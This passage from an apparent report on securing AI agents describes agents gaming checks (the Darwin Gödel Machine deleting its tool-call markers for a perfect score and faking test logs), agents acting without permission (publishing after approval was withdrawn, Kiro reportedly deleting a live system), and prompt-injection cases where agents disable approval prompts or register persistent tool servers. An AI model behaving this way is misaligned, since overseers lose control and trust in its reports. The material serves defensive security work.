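Zhou then tested eight models from five providers as the reviewer. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that had passed the gate, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 good changes used as controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most good changes. Because a second model reviewing the code may miss a third of the defects that reach it or almost none, a firm needs to measure its own reviewer before relying on it.

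The GPT models also sometimes changed their verdicts when Zhou submitted the same defect-free package ten times. This matters because auto_research allows several submissions. If the reviewer misses a bad package 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the package has about a 10% chance of approval within five attempts. Zhou's reviewer keeps no memory between submissions because a claim of earlier approval makes review agents more likely to approve vulnerable code. The harness could instead record rejections and send any rejected package that is resubmitted unchanged to a person.

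To compare costs, Zhou had four coding models write the same tool repeatedly, with the same lead and the same reviewer each time.

| Coding model | Tools committed | Review rejections per trial | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 of 5 | 1.6 | $6.50 | 52 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 of 5 | 2.8 | $16.00 | 90 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 10 | 2.2 | $82.00 | 116 minutes |
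| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 of 5 | 2.8 | $10.80 | 43 minutes |

The costs cover the coder, the lead and the reviewer. With Claude Sonnet 5, the coder accounted for a median of 89% of the total, so review was a small part. The planted-defect benchmark cost $259 for at least 900 reviews across the eight models, or less than 30 cents a review. At that price, the retailer described earlier could run its thirty daily reviews for about $9 instead of using thirty hours of someone's time.

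The reviewer showed no sign of favoring GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from the same provider. It rejected Terra's work as often as GLM's and more often than that of the other two models. But these five trials counted rejections and did not measure whether the accepted tools contained errors that both Terra and the reviewer had missed, so they are no evidence against shared blind spots.

### People as certifiers

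Many firms will want a person to make the final decision, as Zhou does. Zhou has not yet measured how much effort a person needs to verify a tool. The best recent figures on human approval come from a simpler task, deciding whether to let a coding agent run a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. To find out how carefully people check requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, it changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

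The reviewers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had already described this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If one reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, two would catch only about a quarter, even if their lapses were independent. Requiring two signatures is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it looks if both people are clicking through a queue of requests.

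Anthropic's alternative, a model that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic sells this product and published the figures to justify making it the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not hurt them, and people may take more care with their own company's payment system. But neither point explains the decline within a session, and one would expect the same decline at a retailer whose agents submit thirty versions a day.

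People do object when they have something easier to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully than they read a long series of shell commands. Eisenach and colleagues use the same idea in L3M. When a dispute about a command reaches a person, the harness shows the command's effect instead of its text. If an agent edits a build script, a person has to approve it, and the approval applies only to the exact bytes that the person read.

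Asking people for approval too often also leads them to give up the right to decide. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had created standing rules that let some commands run without asking them. Many of those rules covered interpreters such as Python. Such a rule is much the same as admitting run_python to the registry with access to live data.

For a refund tool, the retailer would do better to ask a person rarely and show them a short summary of what the tool will pay, to whom and up to what limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The difficulty is making sure the summary matches what the program does.

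### Proofs that travel with the code

A certifier that cannot decide whether a program is safe may still be able to check a proof that it is. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University used this idea to develop a method called proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to run small untrusted programs, such as network traffic filters, at full speed.

The system's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain areas of memory. The program's author sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The system derives a logical formula from the code that is true only if the code is safe, and checks that the proof establishes this formula. If someone tampers with the code, the formula changes, and the old proof will normally no longer prove it. If the altered program still passes the check, it is still safe under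 the policy.

The system doesn't need to trust the author or know how the author found the proof. This suits agents very well because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense while it looks for a proof. The checker rejects the nonsense and the model has to try again. Unlike a reviewing model, which can be talked into approving bad code, a sound proof checker can't be talked into accepting an invalid proof. The system rejects any tool that comes without a proof, even a good one, as rule C5 allows.

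For decades, proofs took too much work to write for ordinary software, such as a retailer's program for refunding delivery fees. The best-known example of the work involved is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the program.

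Models have quickly changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs that cover every input up to a set size, and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

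EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each proof shows a test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The proofs apply to compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They hold within a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor less common in servers than x86.

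A week later, the security firm Zellic published a proof for x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says the proof covers everything a Linux process does while running one complete program, including the standard C library built into it. Zellic used AI models with guidance from human experts, and aims to make the method reusable for other programs.

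The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, while the new proofs for the 123 libraries show only that the test programs do not crash. A program that refunds every customer twice and then exits normally would satisfy that property. Still, proofs now cost less, which makes them worth considering for an agent's own tools.

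### Who writes the specification

A proof for batch_refund needs a precise statement of what the program should do. Write f(o) for the delivery fee on order o, and r(o) for the total that the retailer has refunded on it. A natural first attempt is

r(o) ≤ f(o) for every order o.

This rules out double payments, but a program that pays nobody also satisfies it, and so does one that refunds customers whose parcels arrived on time. A better version requires r(o) = f(o) if the parcel was late and r(o) = 0 otherwise. This version depends on the definition of "late", and the checker will accept a valid proof even if that definition is bad.

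The model of the outside world can be wrong as well. Suppose the proof assumes that a call to the payment service either pays the customer or reports a failure. Under that assumption, retrying after a failure is safe, and the proof succeeds. But a slow service may pay the customer and then fail to report it, so the proven program retries and pays twice. Similarly, a proof that assumes prices are in euros no longer holds once the database switches to cents.

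Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, separates the claim that an output meets a stated specification from the claim that it is correct in the real world, and tries to prove only the first. In one experiment, a harness allowed an agent's file operations only if Lean could confirm that they met certain conditions. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil introduced, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95%. It blocked no legitimate deletions or similar operations. Lean had checked the conditions correctly, but the conditions left out some kinds of harm, so some unsafe actions still passed. The log showed which clauses were missing.

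The formal-methods firm Runtime Verification sees the same pattern in commercial work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model restate a software kit in formal terms and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their firm sells that expertise, but the refund example supports their claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but notes that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified, and that such systems can still have bugs.

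The agent could also write the specification, and models seem to be good at this. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, although the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. The difference suggests that a specification can look right to a reader without being equivalent to the one the benchmark's makers intended.

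A more serious problem is that an agent that writes both the program and the specification certifies its own work, no matter what the checker does. If a customer plants an exception in a note, the agent can add it to both batch_refund and the definition of a valid refund. The proof will then be correct, but the tool will pay the attacker. An accidental omission will also affect both the program and the specification, just as it would affect a nightly check that the same agent wrote.

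Separation of duty therefore has to apply to the specification, as Eisenach and colleagues want for L3M's own theorems. The retailer could have its finance staff own the refund policy, another model translate it into formal terms, and a person approve the translation. The agent could write any program and any proof but could not change the policy, the list of assumptions or the proof checker. The checker must also reject proofs that rest on assumptions outside that list, and Koomullil's method checks every proof for them.

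This gives the human certifier a job people can do reasonably well, because a refund policy is much shorter than the programs that carry it out and changes less often. One careful reading could cover every later version of batch_refund, as long as each comes with its own proof. The certifier still has to look for missing rules, such as one for parcels that the customer asked to delay, and test the policy against real cases that went wrong. The proof also covers only batch_refund, and tools that are each valid can still do harm in combination.

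Reading the code cannot settle assumptions about what the payment service or the database will do next month. The certificate should list these assumptions so that the harness can check some of them at each call, such as the currency unit and whether the service has already paid for the order.

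## Running: making sure that only approved code runs, on approved data

A certificate for batch_refund is useful only if the harness runs the program the certifier approved, on the orders the certificate covers. The harness has to check both every time an agent calls the tool.

### The invocation check

Suppose agent 2 asks to run batch_refund on the 300 late orders. The harness goes through six steps, and a failure at any of the first four stops the call:

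1. It authenticates the caller by checking agent 2's own credential.
2. It looks up the combination of caller, tool and data in the registry, as rule E2 requires. If the list includes an order that the entry does not cover, the harness refuses the call.
3. It computes the hash of the code it is about to run and compares it with the hash in the certificate.
4. If the approval is valid for only one run, it marks the approval as used.
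5. It runs the program in a sandbox that can reach the order records, the refund ledger and the payment service, but nothing else.
6. It appends an entry to the log with the caller, the tool's hash, the orders and the result.

An agent with write access can defeat the hash comparison if the harness hashes a file and then reopens it to run it, because the agent can change the file in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. To avoid it, the harness can copy the program to a place the agent cannot write to, then hash and run that copy.

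The harness must check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in a single indivisible operation, because otherwise two calls that arrive together could both use it. If the harness does this before the program starts, someone has to issue a new approval after a crash, but that is better than letting a program that crashed at order 150 start again from order 1.

The log also needs an entry before the program starts, or a crash could leave payments with no record. L3M, like Agent libOS, records each action before carrying it out. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a crash before L3M records the result still leaves the outcome unknown. Someone then has to ask the payment service whether the customer received the money.

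A tool that calls other tools needs more than one check at the start. Agent 2 passes batch_refund only a list of order numbers, and the program works out the amounts and calls pay_refund up to 300 times. Each of those calls needs its own check, because the amount and the recipient appear only in the call itself.

The check can also cover where each value came from. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes that text an attacker could have written should never decide which tool runs, whether an approval exists or who receives the effect. Trusted code may extract one narrow value, such as a file path, from that text for one named field. A customer's note could then be quoted in the refund's comment field, but it could not set the amount. In 400 test episodes, coding agents safely completed 231 tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action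 get past the check.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot edit the registry or its own approval settings.

### Jing's test of four separate roles

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of such checks. Jing put four roles between an agent and a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate, ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can submit an action as a shell command or as a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths.

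Jing assumed that the agent itself was hostile, perhaps because of a prompt injection. It could disguise commands, change a script after approval or reuse an old approval, but it could not modify the gate, the policy or the log. The benchmark had 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate by disguising it
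- 31 attempts to change something after approval, or to forge or reuse an approval
- 32 cases with a deliberate fault, such as a missing policy file

Jing compared eight variants of the system, and the table gives the main results for six. The attack column covers 117 of the disguised attacks, because the other five could never have run.

| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
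|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Structured requests only | 22.2% (of 18 attacks) | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a hash check before each run | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The hash check raised the share of attacks on the approvals that were blocked from 61.3% (19 of 31 cases) to 90.3% (28 of 31). It did not affect the disguised attacks, which it is not meant to stop.

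The sandbox alone accounts for the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. The gate has to judge an action from its description, and there are many ways to refer to the same file. The sandbox acts later, once the operating system has worked out which file the program is trying to change. Jing points out that crediting the four roles with the final figure would overstate their contribution.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox, so Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave usable evidence, five (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but for five different attacks, so the close match is partly luck. More convincing evidence comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran with the real sandbox both on and off. Of these, 45 failed with it on and succeeded with it off, and none did the reverse. The test also showed that the sandbox stopped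 programs from writing outside their folder but let one delete a file on another disk volume.

The sandbox was also the only part that blocked legitimate work. The simulation blocked 11 of the 54 normal tasks, but five of those were errors because it treated reading a file as writing to it. The other six give the corrected rate of 11.1%. The gate allowed these six tasks, but the sandbox blocked them because it had a different list of permitted folders. A firm could probably avoid much of this problem by using one list for both.

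Jing counted an action as executed whenever the gate asked for approval, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. These attack rates would be lower if a separate person reviewed the requests and sometimes refused. However, the tests covered only one computer and one operating system, and Jing did not study collusion between agents.

### Defects that only running the system revealed

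The benchmark uncovered four defects in Jing's software that design reviews had missed. Two concerned approvals. At first, an approval covered the request but not the script file it would run, so the agent could get a harmless script approved and then replace it. In two of seven such tests, the replacement script deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the exact bytes of the script, which both the gate and the executor checked, and none of the seven replacement scripts ran.

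Approvals also remained valid after use, so an agent could run an approved action again. The system blocked only 77.8% of these replays at first, and all of them once Jing made every approval single-use. The defect was hard to notice because the log showed an ordinary approval each time. The same defect would let the refund agent execute the same approved payment run twice.

Because of another defect, the log lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A retailer with eight agents paying refunds at the same time could have lost nearly a third of its audit trail. Jing fixed this by making processes take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. The last defect was a programming error that made two kinds of request fail every time, so the system looked stricter, and therefore safer, than it was.

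Checking an approval also takes longer as the log grows. A few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 entries within a month or two, and in a log of that size, checking the oldest approval took 676 milliseconds. Jing reduced this to 228 milliseconds, and reduced checks of recent approvals to less than one millisecond.

### Telling the model to ask first

A simpler safeguard, telling the agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, failed to stop most of the dangerous operations in Jing's test. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and 94.7% of the disguised attacks succeeded.

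The first figure sounds worse than it is because Jing again counted a request for approval as permission, so a model that stopped to ask, as instructed, could add to the failures. Jing counted GPT-6 Astra as permitting every dangerous operation, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. It chose to execute in the other 67.3%, and only a fifth of the cases were normal tasks, so it must have let through many harmful ones without asking.

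The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The policy gate always gives the same answer to the same request under the same policy. It also uses no tokens, whereas the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. An instruction in the prompt may still reduce careless mistakes, but a retailer shouldn't rely on it to protect payments.

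### Write, gate, execute

Operating systems can stop a page of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker who writes data into a program cannot run that data as code. L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues, applies the same rule to agents. The party that writes the code cannot run it. A gate approves the exact bytes by their hash, and another party then runs those bytes without being able to change them.

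The simplest case is a Makefile, a build script that a person must approve after an agent edits it. L3M stores the approval where no agent session can write, as a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts it calls. The agent can start the build only while those files are unchanged, and it cannot pass the build any arguments. batch_refund needs a list of orders, so the harness would have to allow that argument and check it.

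A more restricted kind of Makefile needs no human approval. The harness writes every command in it and puts all the results in one folder, so the agent cannot introduce an unexpected command.

For larger programs, L3M supports using two agents. A builder fetches the outside packages and compiles the program, and a runner executes the result.

| Stage | Agent | What it can read | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
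| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of the packages the program needs | Yes |
| Build | Builder | The source code and the fetched packages | No |
| Run | Runner | The finished program | No |

The agent that started the builder and the runner passes the finished program to the runner by its hash. If a planted instruction takes over the builder, the bad program it produces does nothing until that handover. If one takes over the runner, the runner still cannot change the program and can write only to a new output folder.

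However, building a program also runs code. Build scripts run commands, compilers load plugins, and some languages, including Lean, let a source file run code while the compiler reads it. A builder with no right to run the finished program can therefore still run its own code during the build. The build needs its own sandbox, as Eisenach and colleagues stress, and should have no access to the payment service or its passwords.

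A matching hash shows only that the runner received what the builder produced, so the handover doesn't certify the program, which could still be bad. If a certifier has read the source code, someone also has to establish that the finished program came from that source. L3M doesn't require two agents, and its isolation of the stages depends on the container software following its instructions, which Eisenach and colleagues state as an assumption. The refund agent could follow most of this scheme, but its runner would need a connection to the payment service.

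### Plugin4Shell: approved versions that nobody compared

Plugins are packages of add-ons, such as skills and scripts, that users install from an online marketplace. To stop the code from changing after review, a marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot of the code. In September 2026, the security firm AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents had not compared hashes when they installed plugins.

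AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. The user did not have to click anything, and the plugin then had the same access as the agent. A careful marketplace could not fully prevent this, because the error was in the agents. The simple remedy is for the agent to compare the code it received with the pin and stop if they differ (Constantin, 2026).

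AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September and found very different responses:

- Anthropic confirmed to AIR on June 17 that it had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, but the release notes don't mention the fix.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and its list of changes includes the new check.
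- Google told AIR in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, because it is retiring the product.
- GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had no reported fix. Its documentation described pinned plugins as protected against later changes to the repository.

AIR sells a competing marketplace and a filter for add-ons, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Anthropic and OpenAI both issued fixes, which confirms that the flaw was real. Four companies made the same mistake in a feature whose only purpose was to keep the code from changing.

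### Content that changes after review

A correct hash check would not have stopped an earlier demonstration by AIR. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that in June the firm published a skill that contained no malicious code but sent agents to a web page for further content. AIR ran several security scanners on it, including products from Cisco and NVIDIA, and all of them marked it as safe. The firm then changed the web page but not the skill's own files, so their hash would still have matched.

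AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR later described this as having "seized control" of them, but the test was harmless and collected only email addresses. Whatever the true number, no review of a file can cover a page that its owner can rewrite the next day. Red Hat (2026) describes the same problem with plugins that connect to a remote server, because the server's owner can change its replies without any new commit or review.

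Both cases involve code from strangers, whereas the retailer's agents write batch_refund themselves. But an agent that can write to the folder where its tools are stored has much the same power as a plugin's owner, because it can change what a tool's name refers to after someone has approved the tool. The harness should therefore keep approved programs where agents cannot write, and compare the hash on every call, not only at installation.

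A self-written tool can also depend on outside content. Suppose batch_refund downloads a courier's web page to find out which parcels were late. Whoever controls that page can decide who receives a refund without changing the program. If the information rarely changes, the certifier can approve a saved copy with its own hash. Otherwise the page is raw input, and rule C5 requires the program to handle anything the page might contain. The program should never download and run code, since nobody has certified that code.

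### Approvals that expire before the payment

Permission can change even if the code and data stay the same. Suppose a manager approves a refund run at 9:00, learns that the courier's records were wrong, and withdraws the approval at 9:10. If the agent has already read the approval and starts the run at 9:15, a hash check won't catch the problem because every hash still matches.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the flaws. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the person approving it could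 not see. One of the 17, a Claude Code advisory about a pinned plugin, matches AIR's disclosure.

Two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved action without checking whether the approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which means checking the permission at the moment when an action takes permanent effect. For a refund, that is when the payment service sends the money. At that moment, five conditions must hold:

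- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The payment matches the one that the approval names.
- Nobody has cancelled the task that the payment belongs to.

The evidence for all five must belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves a refund based on version 7 of an order record. The record then changes to version 8 because a new scan shows when the parcel arrived. A second manager approves the refund based on version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A faulty check could combine the first manager's approval, which is still in force, with the second manager's evidence about version 8. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, but no valid approval covers the refund based on version 8.

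The service must also check the approval and make the payment in one indivisible step, or someone could withdraw the approval in between. This is difficult when one system holds the approvals and another sends the money. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a reservation for one exact payment. The reservation works once and expires after a set time, and the payment service uses it up as it pays.

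Withdrawing an approval does not cancel existing reservations. If reservations last for a time τ and each system's clock is wrong by at most ε, a payment can still go through up to τ + 2ε after the approval system issued the reservation. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes slow payments more likely to fail.

Reservations would also help with the double payment. If batch_refund retries because the payment service is slow, and presents the same reservation, the service refuses the second payment. This works only if the program doesn't request a new reservation for each attempt.

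### Whether agents notice that permission has gone

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice the change by themselves. The agents worked on 18 tasks under a prompt that permitted an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received a notice of the change, and others had a tool for looking up the current status. The service did not check for permission, and the table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without it.

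| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.

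Without a signal, the agents could detect only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools, and even in those 14 cases GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead eight times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 nine times. A notice worked very well for the three stronger models. Relying on the agents to look up the status themselves was less reliable, because most of the models often didn't do it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12.

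Notice of a permission change helps only if it arrives before the agent's last decision. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, the permission changed after the model had made its request, so the model could not react and only a check by the service could stop the action.

In another test, agents fixed a software bug and then published the result. The owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the release service checked only that the files were unchanged, the three stronger models published without permission in all 12 of their runs. When it also checked the approval, none of them could. In 11 of the 12 runs with the approval check, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions named as the alternative and which it had separate permission to use. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

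The protected service stopped every unauthorised action, which is unsurprising because the experiment used the same rule to block actions and to judge them. Deciding what the rule should include is the difficult part, because the payment service can check a condition such as the currency unit only if someone thought to list it in the certificate.

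## Changing the permission lists: documented failures when the agent could do it itself

The harness's checks before each call all rely on stored records (the credentials, the registry and the certificates), so an agent that can write to those records can bypass the checks. For example, it can add an entry for an uncertified version of batch_refund, and the harness will then run that version and log an ordinary call. Rule E2 requires c ∈ L, where L is the registry's list of permitted calls and c is one combination of caller, tool and data. An agent that can replace L with L ∪ {c} can satisfy this rule for any c.

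Rule E4 is meant to prevent this by letting only a certifier who is not allowed to run the program change the lists. Without E4, an entry in the registry is no evidence that anyone certified the tool, so the other rules protect very little.

A coding agent has to write files, and its settings are also files, often in the folder where it works. This can let the agent change its own permissions, which designers rarely intend, and several of the recorded failures began this way.

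### Copilot's approval setting

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor could create and change files in a developer's project without asking. The editor normally asked the developer to confirm commands. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how the agent could also edit the file that contained the setting for those confirmations. An instruction planted in source code or on a web page could lead the agent to switch them off, after which it could run any command on the developer's machine.

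The developer's click was the only certification a command received. The agent could write a command, remove the need for approval and run the command, so it held all three rights.

The blog's author reported the flaw to Microsoft on June 29, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, said it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), lists no known exploitation. It classes the flaw as command injection, in which hostile text becomes part of a command. That classification omits the mistake that matters most here, which was storing the approval setting where the agent could write. Rule E4 would have stopped the change because it bars the principal that runs the commands from altering the rules for approving them.

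Embrace The Red suggests that a person should ideally approve every change to a file. That would remove much of the benefit of an agent that edits files all day. Protecting only the files that hold permissions is much less disruptive, but someone has to find them all. The same post mentions build tasks, tool settings and the configuration of any other coding agent that the developer uses in the folder.

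### Cursor's missing list

Cursor, another AI code editor, did protect some of these files. Like many agents, it can use tool servers, programs that supply extra tools through a shared standard called MCP. A configuration file lists the servers to start, so adding a server to the file is a way of admitting new tools.

In Cursor versions before 1.3.9, the agent needed approval to edit an existing file of this kind but not to create one, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025). A project with no list of tool servers therefore had less protection than one that already had a list. An agent taken over by planted text could write the first list itself and have an attacker's program run as a tool server. SecurityWeek gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and credits its discovery to the security firm Aim Labs. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor acknowledged that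 an attacker could run code "by adding it as a new MCP server". The company fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

The agent could create a tool's entry, admit the tool and cause it to run, with no separate certifier. Rule E4 would have prevented this because it applies to creating a list as well as editing one. A missing list is in effect an empty list, and writing the first entry changes it.

### A tool server that later sessions would load

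A coding agent usually reads a text file of instructions in the folder where it starts. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious file of this kind in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but told OpenAI's agent Codex to install a known malicious package. The company said that it blocked the installation before any code ran, and that nobody knew how the file had got there.

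Forever then gave Codex the same file on an isolated machine. David (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Codex registered a new tool server in its machine-wide settings, so later sessions in any folder would load it. The file also included an instruction for Codex to start a second session with the approval prompts and the sandbox switched off.

One session had therefore admitted a tool for every later session, which Rule E4 forbids. The extra session breaks a different principle, which L3M enforces: an agent may pass on only rights it already holds.

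Forever reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of its tests on Codex. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package, and the company ran the real one only once. It also wrote its own instructions for Claude Code, which aimed to redirect the agent's traffic and obtained a login token in about half of the tests. Forever's claims about how many companies are exposed are harder to interpret, because it says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using coding agents at all. David could not check these figures independently, and Forever sells protection against this kind of attack.

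Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as designed. David reports that OpenAI's documentation says Codex reads these files before it starts work. But an agent can follow a folder's instructions without being able to change settings for the whole machine. A harness could keep those settings outside the agent's sandbox and require a person to approve each new tool server. The planted file could then still mislead the current session but could not give the next one a new tool.

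Criminals already exploit this kind of persistence. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that malware in the Shai-Hulud family has written itself into the settings of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code. Removing the infected package may not remove the malware, because the settings are stored outside the package.

### Amazon's Kiro and the missing second approval

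Permissions can also be wrong without the agent changing them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had at least two outages after engineers let AI coding tools make changes without oversight. In one of them, the coding agent Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate a system that customers used, which caused a 13-hour outage. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

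Amazon disputed the story in a public reply. It blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The December 2025 outage affected, in one region, only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage, and it called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". In a statement printed by The Decoder (2026), Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

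The two accounts differ over whether the AI was to blame, but agree on much of what matters for separation of duty. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. If the Financial Times is right that the engineers let the agent work without intervening, Kiro could both create a change and run it on a live system, and nobody certified the change first.

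The relevant rule is C3, which requires someone to certify that the list of permissions respects separation of duty. Rule E4 would not have prevented the outage, since neither account suggests that Kiro changed its own permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. Clark and Wilson wrote their rules for people, and an overly broad role violates those rules whether a person or an agent uses it.

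Mandatory review restores the missing certifier, but The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers an agent's access. The change was narrower than some later coverage implied. After separate outages on its retail site, Amazon told Fortune (2026) in March that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### The coding agent that removed its own logging

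An agent that cannot edit a check can still defeat it by changing the evidence the check relies on. The company Sakana AI and a laboratory at the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software and tests each new version. In experiments in 2025, its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

The agent sometimes pretended to use a tool. In one case it wrote a log showing that its tests had passed when it had never run them, and later relied on that log as if it were real. The researchers therefore asked it to make fewer false tool calls and scored each version on how well it did.

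According to Zhou's summary, the agent's software printed a marker whenever it called a tool. When the model faked a call, it copied the marker into its own text, and a separate script counted these copies to score the agent. One version of the agent removed the code that printed the markers. The model kept faking calls but had no markers to copy, so the script counted no false calls and gave a perfect score.

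Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent removed the markers even though the researchers had explicitly told it not to. They noticed because the system records every change between versions. Sakana says this case was easy to detect but that preventing such behaviour needs more work. The experiments ran in a sandbox under human supervision, so the false score did no outside harm.

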